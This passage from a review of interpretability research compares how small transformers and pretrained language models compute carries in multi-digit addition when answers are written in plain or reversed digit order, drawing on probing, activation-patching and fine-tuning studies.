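In principle, reversed answers let a model work out each carry from the digit it has just written, while plain answers force it to work out carries from the operands. To test whether trained models differ in this way, researchers look for traces of the calculation in the models' activations, or interfere with the calculation and see what changes.

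### What the network has worked out at the equals sign

The best-controlled comparison is the tokenization experiment by Baeumel and colleagues. They trained models to add three-digit numbers, with the operands and the answers each written as either digit tokens or whole-number tokens. They trained each of the four combinations with ten random seeds and 18 settings of the learning rate and weight decay, for a total of 720 models. Every number was padded with leading zeros to three digits where necessary, and no sum was larger than 999.

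Models that wrote single digits learned faster whether their operands were given as digits or as whole numbers. For models that wrote whole numbers, the operand format also mattered. In the reversed format, the five best whole-number-output models averaged 98.9% with digit operands and 85.3% with whole-number operands. The output format therefore explains most, but not all, of the difference in learning.

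In the reversed format, probes at the equals sign could largely read all three answer digits from models that wrote whole numbers, but only the first from models that wrote single digits. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the plain format. The table shows how often a linear probe on the last layer of the models that wrote single digits could read digits the model had not yet reached. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

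| Operands | Answer order | Second answer digit | Third answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Reversed | 11% | 10% |
| Single digits | Plain | 29% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Reversed | 12% | 18% |
| Whole numbers | Plain | 69% | 56% |

The plain models in this table got all 500 test sums right, and the reversed ones got at least 97.6% right, so an earlier stage of learning can't explain why the plain models held more information.

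Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between what the loss rewards and what the task requires. For 128+367, the first digit of a plain answer is 4, but it would be 5 if the tens column carried. The model therefore needs information about the tens column when the loss doesn't yet reward predicting the tens digit.

The plain models seem to have encoded more than the carry. A column that carries tends to leave a low digit in the answer, so for the sums the researchers chose, a probe could predict the answer's tens digit correctly about 18% of the time from the tens column's carry alone. The probes were more accurate than that, especially with whole-number operands. They may have detected traces of the operands' tens digits, which the model needs to compute the carry.

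### What the probes leave open

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the reversed models compute their digits one at a time. The probes support this, but they covered only the equals sign. A model could add the tens column at an earlier position, such as the one where it reads the second operand's tens digit, and retrieve the result later. Training can encourage this because later positions can attend to earlier ones, so the loss on a later digit also adjusts the activations at earlier positions.

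The results also depended on the type of probe. One type looked for digits arranged in a circle, and it failed on the models that used whole numbers throughout, even though those models got most of their answers right. A more powerful type could read later answer digits better than chance in the middle layers of reversed models with whole-number operands, but the researchers suspect that the probe was partly doing the addition itself.

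The experiment shows that digit order changes what equally capable networks represent at the equals sign. It doesn't establish how the networks compute carries, because the researchers didn't alter any activations to test which ones the networks used.

### A plain adder that looks two columns down

Researchers have traced the calculation in much more detail for the plain format. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez analyzed a one-layer model with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. Before the model writes a digit in the middle of the answer, each head attends to the operand digits of a different column.

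| Head | Column | What the head contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Third | The current one | The sum of the two digits, ignoring carries |
| Second | One below | Whether the digits sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less |
| First | Two below | Whether the digits sum to 10 or more |

The rest of the layer combines these results. The third head has ten possible values, the second has three and the first has two, so the rest of the layer has to match each of the 60 combinations to the correct digit. Quirke and Barez believe it memorizes them, but they didn't test this. For the next answer digit, all three heads move down one column.

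To check what the heads do, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. Replacing the third head's output raised the loss on sums that needed no carry from 0.05 to 3.7, which is worse than random guessing. Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Further tests showed that the model uses nothing it computed before the equals sign. When they disabled all three heads at one position, usually only one answer digit was wrong. The model therefore seems to work out each digit without reusing its work on the previous one.

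This is the truncated lookahead described earlier, limited to two lower columns. The model can add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9. It fails on 445+555, where the carry has to pass through two such columns.

A rule that looks two columns down would get 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. In a follow-up study, Quirke, Barez and Neo trained another one-layer model to reproduce the original, and it failed on 1.26% of a million test sums. One example in the follow-up doesn't quite fit, because the model answers 555+446 with 0901, as a rule that looks only one column down would, instead of the two-column rule's 0001. But a one-column rule would fail on about 17% of random sums, so the two-column rule fits the measured accuracy much better.

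### A second layer makes the lookahead complete

In the follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, all with plain answers, to find out how a network could handle long carry chains. Training on more sums with such chains made a one-layer model learn faster but didn't lower its final loss. Adding attention heads or extra tokens between the question and the answer didn't help either. The smallest network that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each.

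The two-layer addition models for 5 to 13 digits failed on at most three sums in a million. The 14-digit model failed on 199 and the 15-digit model on 10. These failure rates are low enough to rule out most truncated rules. For example, a rule limited to looking five columns down would fail on about 22 in a million random ten-digit sums, but the ten-digit model failed on none.

Quirke and colleagues describe the method in terms of three classes: 1 for a column that sums to 10 or more, 0 for one that sums to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, for one that sums to 9. In the lowest column, a sum of 9 has class 0. The network combines the class $X$ of a column with the class $Y$ of the columns below it by the rule

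$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X,Y)=\begin{cases}Y & \text{if } X=U\\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A complete lookahead on 445+555 starts with the classes U, U and 1, from the highest column down. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the third gives 1, so there is a carry into the thousands column.

In one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues matched the steps to positions in the text.

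| Token just read | What the network computes there |
|---|---|
| Second operand's hundreds digit | Class of the hundreds column |
| Second operand's tens digit | Class of the tens column |
| Second operand's ones digit | Carry out of the tens column |
| Equals sign | Carry out of the highest column, which is the first answer digit |
| First answer digit | Sum of the highest column, plus the carry from the column below |
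| Later answer digits | The same for each lower column |

Unlike the one-layer model, this network starts working on the carries while it is still processing the question, and it uses some of these early results for several answer digits. A probe at the equals sign alone could miss this early computation.

When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, it already has an accurate carry from the tens column. Activation patching showed that it classifies the tens column again anyway, and uses the earlier result only if the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think that during training the network first learned this simpler classification, which is enough for about 90% accuracy, and later added the accurate carry calculation for the rare cases the classification gets wrong.

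### How strong is the evidence for complete lookahead?

Quirke and colleagues tested the carries directly in four models by swapping in activations from a sum that differed in the deciding carry. Only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. Swaps between sums with the same carry had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they kept only the 48 of 152 components that their analysis had identified and replaced the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components. In a harsher test, they kept the identified components but replaced the rest with values from different sums, and the model retained 62%.

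The exact steps are less certain. In the algorithm the paper describes, the model has settled all the carries by the time it reaches the equals sign. But the paper's own probes found settled carries only later, close to where the model writes the digits that need them, and patching suggested that the carries didn't come from the equals sign. The experiments also couldn't show that any single head picks out the column that decides a carry. The networks contain several copies of the same information, so removing one component often has little effect.

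An automated search found the same set of subtasks in all 27 addition and mixed addition-subtraction models that had fewer than ten failures per million sums. The heads that did each subtask varied between models. Detailed patching covered only four of these models, so the main evidence for the other 23 is this search and tests that removed components.

The one-layer and two-layer models write their answers in the same order, but the one-layer model looks ahead only two columns, while the two-layer model looks ahead as far as necessary. The plain format requires some lookahead, but the network's depth determines how much the model can learn. When Quirke and Barez changed the format slightly by adding a plus sign in front of every answer, a one-layer model still learned essentially the same method, with the same failures.

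### Writing all the digits at once

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied a larger difference in output. The main experiments used two-layer networks that produce all three digits of a sum at once, one at each of three equals signs after the question, so no digit can depend on an answer digit already written.

In these networks, the first layer adds the digits of each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, and it tends to treat sums of 9 as a special case. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns receive a carry, and the last part of the network adds it. When Kruthoff disabled that last part, digits that needed no carry were still right at least about 90% of the time. Among digits that did need a carry, 86% to 100% were too low by exactly one, depending on the place and the type of sum.

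Kruthoff found the same division of work in small models that write one digit at a time. The output format could still select the procedure, because a model that writes plain answers and one that writes all the digits at once must both produce the highest answer digit without having the lower ones as input. If the procedure depends on which digits are already in the text, we should expect these models to use similar methods.

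The task was also too small to reveal much about lookahead. No sum exceeded 999, so a carry could pass through at most one column that summed to 9. A network that used digits up to two columns down would therefore behave exactly like one with complete lookahead. In Kruthoff's tests, networks trained on three-digit sums scored only 10% to 15% on six-digit sums, but adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought them close to perfect.

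### What researchers have found in reversed-format adders

No published analysis of a reversed-format adder seems to be as detailed as the work on plain-format ones. The best internal evidence comes from the attention patterns already described, which show that models trained by Gopalani and Hu, by Cho and colleagues and, for multiplication, by Qiu and colleagues attend to digits they have already written. Cho and colleagues conclude that their model has separate parts for adding digits and predicting the carry, and they compare this with the subtasks that Quirke and Barez found.

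Models in both formats may therefore divide addition into the same parts and differ mainly in how they find the carry. But there is more than one way to find the carry from a written digit. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) includes a hand-built network that subtracts a column's written digit from the sum of its operand digits. If the result is 9 or 10, the column carried. In 128+367, the ones column gives 15−5=10, so it carried, and the tens column gives 8−9=−1, so it didn't.

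Without a carry, the difference is always 0 or −1. A network could use any cutoff between these values and the ones that occur with a carry, for example treating a difference of 5 or more as a carry. These methods agree with the sum-to-9 rule on correct sums and differ only if someone changes the digits.

### Changing the digits already written

Lee and colleagues put errors in the first two answer digits of their three-digit addition models and checked the third digit that the model wrote. In one version, they replaced both digits with random ones. In the other, they changed only the second digit, by one up or down, treating 9 and 0 as neighbours.

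| Change to the earlier digits | Model | Third digit correct | Correct or off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | Plain | 49.9% | 61.6% |
| Both random | Reversed | 81.3% | 100% |
| Second digit off by one | Plain | 99.9% | 100% |
| Second digit off by one | Reversed | 90.5% | 100% |

The reversed model's third digit, the hundreds digit, was never wrong by more than one, so the model must have added the hundreds column correctly every time and made mistakes only with the carry. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned the simple local function they expected.

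The exact scores also provide a way to test the carry rules. The table shows how often each rule would give the wrong carry if all operand digits were random. The ranges account for random replacements that may have left one of the two digits unchanged.

| How the model finds the carry | Errors with random digits | Errors with the tens digit off by one |
|---|---|---|
| From the operands alone | 0% | 0% |
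| Sum of 10 or more, or sum of 9 with a 0 written | 5% | 7% |
| Written digit at least 5 below the column's sum | 21–23% | 9.5% |
| Written digit below the column's sum | 30–33% | 22% |
| Written digit exactly 9 or 10 below the column's sum | 41–45% | 30% |
| Reversed model of Lee and colleagues | 18.7% | 9.5% |

Changes to the written digits made a difference, so the model can't have worked out its carries from the operands alone. It can't have used only the sum-to-9 rule either, because only one tens column in ten sums to 9. That rule could cause at most 10% errors, about half of what Lee and colleagues found with random digits.

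The cutoff of 5 fits best. It predicts the second result almost exactly and the first to within a few points. Any cutoff from 2 to 8 gives the same 9.5% when the digit is off by one, because the rule then fails only when the change turns a 9 into a 0 or a 0 into a 9. Lee and colleagues could check this by looking at which sums their model got wrong, but they report only the totals.

So the reversed model probably compared the written digit with the sum of its column, rather than checking whether the column summed to 9. It may also have relied partly on the operands, which would explain why random digits caused slightly fewer errors than the cutoff predicts. The model never saw wrong digits in training and could treat them differently from correct ones, but the result is still good evidence that it used the written digit to find the carry.

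### Why the plain model did so badly

The comparison between the plain and reversed models is uneven, which weakens Lee and colleagues' interpretation of the plain model's 50% score as evidence of a more complicated method. If the answer has three digits, the third digit of a plain answer is the ones digit, which needs no carry. A model could get that digit right from two operand digits, whether it had complete lookahead, a truncated rule or no method for carries at all.

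The plain model could clearly do this, since it wrote the correct third digit 99.9% of the time when only the second digit was off by one. Its accuracy on complete sums was probably below 90%, so it was less fully trained than the reversed model, but it had little trouble with the ones digit.

With random digits, most of the model's mistakes were not close to the correct answer. Its scores are about what we would expect if it wrote the correct digit 44% of the time and an unrelated digit otherwise. This is possibly because it lost track of which place came next, since the answers weren't padded and varied in length. If the text reads `128+367=13`, the model could treat the 1 as the start of a four-digit answer and write a tens digit next. Changing only the second digit wouldn't cause this problem, because the first digit would still be correct.

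It's unclear whether this would happen in more than half of all cases, and nobody has repeated the test with padded answers. The result shows that the plain model depended on the digits it had written, but not that it needed them for carries. The plain models that Quirke and colleagues analyzed had a fixed answer length, so a wrong first digit would not make the place value of the next digit ambiguous in the same way.

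### Different algorithms, or stages of one?

Within the plain format, the models seem to use different stages of one method. To work out a carry, a model can use one lower column, then two, and finally as many as the carry chain spans. The two-layer network seems to have kept its early calculation and added a correction for the rare cases. More layers and suitable training data let a network reach the later stages.

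Reading the carry from a written digit isn't part of this path. A plain model can't read the carry from the next lower column's digit because it hasn't written that digit yet, and more training wouldn't change this. Together with the corrupted-digit test, this makes it likely that fully trained plain and reversed models often find their carries by different methods.

But the order in which reversed models learn their digits suggests that some start with lookahead. They might later switch to using the written digits, or use both. In that case, a half-trained reversed model could differ from a finished one as much as models trained on the two formats differ from each other.

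Whether the two formats produce different algorithms depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. Models trained on either format may well add each column and include the carry from the column below, but they probably get that carry from different places, so a description that specifies the source would probably distinguish them. Under the causal definition given earlier, both networks could have a variable for each carry, but changing a lower operand digit while leaving the written answer alone would affect that variable differently in each.

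The evidence for this difference comes from networks that shared little besides the task. The detailed circuits were found in models with one to three layers, trained on many specially chosen sums, while the corrupted-digit test used a six-layer model with different training data. Baeumel and colleagues used the same architecture for both digit orders, but their probes measured what information could be read at one position, not where the carries came from.

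A more direct test would be to give a reversed model the text `381+611=00` and see which digit it writes next. The correct sum is 992, so both written digits are wrong. A model that computes the carry from the operands should write 9 for the hundreds digit, because neither lower column carries. A model that relies on the written digits should write 0, because a 0 under 8+1 indicates a carry under every local rule. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether a model switches from one method to the other.

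## Do the findings hold for pretrained language models?

Nearly all numbers in ordinary text are written with the highest digit first, so a pretrained language model has had little training on reversed ones. Any advantage of reversing the answer's digits has to outweigh this unfamiliarity. Whether it does depends on the task and on whether researchers train the model on the reversed format or only request it in the prompt.

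### Fine-tuning GPT-3 in 2023

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, giving each model four passes through 1,000 problems in one format. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,000 new problems. The results date from 2023, when the models were already old, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do.

| Task and model | Plain | Reversed | Short scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
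|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Davinci (largest) | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Addition, Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Addition, Ada (smallest) | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, Davinci | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction, Curie | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction, Ada | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

The reversed and short scratchpad formats both helped all three models with addition. Lee and colleagues write in one passage that these formats did worse than the plain one, but their results show this only for subtraction.

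If GPT-3 had to unlearn the plain format, as they suggest, addition should have suffered too, because the model had presumably learned to write sums and differences the same way. The plain addition score is the unusual one. Davinci got only 34% of plain sums right, compared with 84.8% of plain differences, whereas small models trained from scratch found plain addition slightly easier than plain subtraction. Each combination of operation and format has a single score with no measure of variation, so some of the contrast could be chance.

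The short scratchpad's 15.4% on subtraction is also hard to explain by habit alone. Its steps use unusual notation, such as a borrow written as a carry of −1, but the detailed scratchpad uses the same notation and reached 99.5%. The main difference is that the detailed version writes out the two digits to subtract in each column, while the short version leaves the model to find them. Those digits may be inside tokens that hold several digits, because the researchers put spaces between digits only in the plain and reversed formats.

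Writing out more steps didn't always help. When Curie had to compute sines to within 0.005, it scored 80.8% with plain answers and 15% with a detailed scratchpad. As in the small models, a scratchpad helped little when each step was a hard calculation.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, but in those experiments they compared ways of tokenizing numbers, not digit orders. The pretrained GPT-2 learned addition better than the same network trained from scratch.

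### Switching from one format to another

The best support for the habit explanation comes from small models that had never seen ordinary text. Lee and colleagues trained models on three-digit sums and then on four-digit sums, sometimes changing the format in between. Models learned fastest when the format stayed the same. After a change, they often did worse than a network that started from random weights and had no experience with addition.

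This is an extreme case, because every example the models had seen was in the old format. A network can learn two formats side by side. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of Shakespeare's plays, plain sums and detailed scratchpads, and put solved examples before each test question. With 40,000 plain sums in the training data, the model added almost perfectly in the plain format.

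The solved examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of text to continue. In a model trained only on plain sums, examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well as correct ones. A pretrained model may therefore not need to unlearn plain answers if the prompt indicates when to use another format.

### Reordered answers in Qwen-Math

Yang and colleagues, who tried every digit order on small GPT models, also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained math model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of five tasks, using 90% of all possible problems and up to 30 passes through the data. The last column shows the order they selected with their mutual-information rule.

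| Task | Plain | Reversed | Mutual-information order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 94.1% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Logarithm of a four-digit number | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.0% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Chickens and rabbits | 84.7% | 96.9% | 99.4% |

Reversing the answer's digits raised addition accuracy by 15 points in the small GPT but by only half a point with the pretrained model. Earlier exposure to numbers in the usual order didn't make reversed answers harder to learn, at least with this much training, but accuracy was already so high without reversal that it could improve little.

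The logarithm and divisor results show roughly how much the scores vary by chance. For both tasks the rule chose the reversed order, so the last two columns should be equal, but they differ by 0.6 points in each case. The gain in addition is no larger than that, although scores so close to 100% probably vary less. Changing the order clearly helps on the chicken and rabbit puzzles, though the earlier caution about how few of them have a solution still applies.

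No digit order kept the model accurate on long multiplication. The researchers trained it on products of two numbers with the same number of digits, from three to eight, using 90,000 examples at each length. Accuracy fell sharply in every order and collapsed at the longest lengths, though it held up somewhat longer with the mutual-information order. The researchers drew the factors uniformly, so the longer problems included almost none of the one-digit factors that Shen and colleagues found essential. The lack of these easy examples may explain the collapse better than pretraining does.

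### Asking for reversed answers without training

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested what happens when a model gets no practice in the new format. The study compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The first was trained on example answers (SFT), the second also on preferences between answers (DPO), and the finished model also with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

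The sums had two, four or six digits. For reversed answers, Dalton told the models to write the result from right to left, for example 6912 as 2196. In another condition, the answers were plain but the operands had a vertical bar between digits, as in `1|2|8`. The models answered every problem twice, once directly and once after working step by step.

| Version | Standard format | Reversed answer | Bars between operand digits |
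|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.6% | 22.7% | 62.5% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Finished model | 85.9% | 56.9% | 56.3% |

Reversal lowered accuracy in all three versions, but in the finished model the bars lowered it just as much, even though they left the answer unchanged. Much of that model's difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar formats in general. The comparison is rough, because each format had its own set of problems (384 in the standard format and 192 in each of the others) and the scores exclude responses that hit the length limit.

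The scores combine direct answers with those that followed written reasoning. This matters for reversal because a model that reasons first can add in the usual way and then copy the result backwards. Its mistakes might then be copying errors, and we could learn little from them about whether the reversed order makes addition easier.

Dalton separates the two kinds of answer only for the standard format. On problems where both responses were complete, written reasoning raised the finished model's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The first version gained 5.0 points and the other earlier version lost 2.6, but both changes could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the first version's gain and the finished model's.

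Olmo was most accurate, at 97% to 100%, on sums where a carry ran through every column, whereas the small plain models had most trouble with long carry chains. But these sums may have been unusually easy or familiar for Olmo. The test sum 9999+1 also appeared in its training data, and 30 of the 128 test sums at each length were duplicates, so the group with long chains may have contained few different sums.

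### Written carries and hidden carries

The same study tested whether Olmo uses the steps it writes. On ten problems, the first version of Olmo had reached a wrong answer when it wrote out steps, although both it and the finished model could answer correctly without them. Dalton gave each model those faulty steps and let it finish. The first version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the finished model on seven. Pretrained models can therefore follow written steps even when they would do better without them.

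Dalton also blocked the finished model's attention to two neighbouring statements, one that established a carry and one that used it. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for a random pair. Blocking only the statement that used the carry did little more harm than blocking a random one, probably because the model could still find the carry in the previous statement. Blocking both statements also disturbed digits in other columns, so the lost carry wasn't the only cause of the errors.

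A carry that the model used internally was much harder to find. Probes at the end of the question read incoming carries with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton tried to make the model continue as if a carry had changed by swapping activations between 64 pairs of sums. Direct patching never produced the expected answer. A more flexible method that learned which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the first version and 12.5% in the finished model.

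In small plain adders, by contrast, Quirke and colleagues could change a single answer digit by patching its carry. Olmo may spread the carry over many positions, or read it again from the written steps after a patch. Olmo could still have a carry variable despite the failure, but nobody has traced one there as fully as in the small networks.

### When several digits share a token

The tokenizer also affects whether reversal changes the order of calculation. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama give each digit its own token, as most small models do, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a single token for each number of up to three digits.

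With three-digit tokens, 495 and 594 are one token each, so reversing the answer to 128+367 doesn't change which digit comes first. The model has to produce all three at once. Longer answers still have a token order, but the tokens can split the digits awkwardly. For 8465+3541=12006, a tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits the plain answer into 120 and 06, and the reversed answer into 600 and 21. To write 600, the model needs the digits in the three lowest columns of the operands, which are spread over four tokens because the operands are split into 846 and 5, and 354 and 1.

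Grouping digits from the right would keep the columns together. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that switching to this direction improved arithmetic. *TokEval* (2026) measures how closely a tokenizer follows right-aligned groups of three. The ideal split of 12345 is 12 and 345, so a tokenizer that produces 123 and 45 scores zero on that number.

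Models are also hard to compare when they group digits into tokens differently. Baeumel and colleagues, whose controlled experiment separated input from output tokens, point out that two models given the same addition problem can have different tasks. A model that writes one digit per token gets a separate training signal for each digit, while a model that writes 578 as one token gets no credit for the 5 and the 7 if the last digit is wrong. If the second model scores lower, it may be worse at arithmetic, or it may have had a harder task to learn. The same problem affects a comparison of an early Llama model with a newer one.

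Baeumel and colleagues checked whether 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning, from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, mentioned how their models tokenized numbers. Only 11 did. Another 83 compared models that tokenize digits separately with models that group them, without pointing out the difference. Of the rest, 20 used only one kind of model, and 6 used models whose tokenizers couldn't be determined.

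The survey shows that the problem is common, but not how much it distorts the results. Baeumel and colleagues say the distortion may be very small in some papers. Large models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so nobody can separate the two effects without training a new model. Written reasoning could also reduce the difference, because it lets a model work out a long number in smaller pieces before answering.

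### Which findings carry over?

The table compares the main findings from small models with results from pretrained ones, including some from earlier sections.

| Finding in small models | Evidence from pretrained models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps reduce the examples needed for addition | All three GPT-3 models scored at least 99.5% after 1,000 examples | Reproduced |
| Reversal helps with addition | Large gain in Davinci, half a point in Qwen-Math | Reproduced, but the size varies |
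| Reversal helps with subtraction | All three GPT-3 models did worse | Failed |
| Markers help models find the right digits | Ebrahimi and colleagues' markers worked in fine-tuned models | Reproduced in modest-sized models |
| Reversal with padding makes long multiplication learnable | None | Untested |
| Models learn the highest digit of a sum first | None | Untested |
| Digit order changes where the model gets its carries | None | Untested |

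"Untested" means that none of these studies ran the experiment on a pretrained model. Even the successful results don't show whether a format helps with numbers longer than those in training. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments with T5, plain answers worked far better than reversed ones on such numbers.

Some findings vary even between models trained only on arithmetic, so pretraining isn't always the reason a result fails to transfer. *Number Cookbook* (2024) tested reversal, padding and markers on models with about 100 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to eight digits. It notes that reversal can help with carries in only a small share of sums, and it did not find the benefit from markers that Zhou, Alon and colleagues had reported. The short training numbers may explain this, since the recipe of Zhou, Alon and colleagues also failed to generalize when the training numbers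 had at most ten digits.

To test whether digit order changes how a pretrained model carries digits, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model with digit tokens, one on plain answers and one on reversed answers to the same sums. Once both were accurate, they could give the reversed copy the wrong-digit test proposed for small models. Yang and colleagues have already done this fine-tuning with Qwen-Math, but they measured only accuracy.
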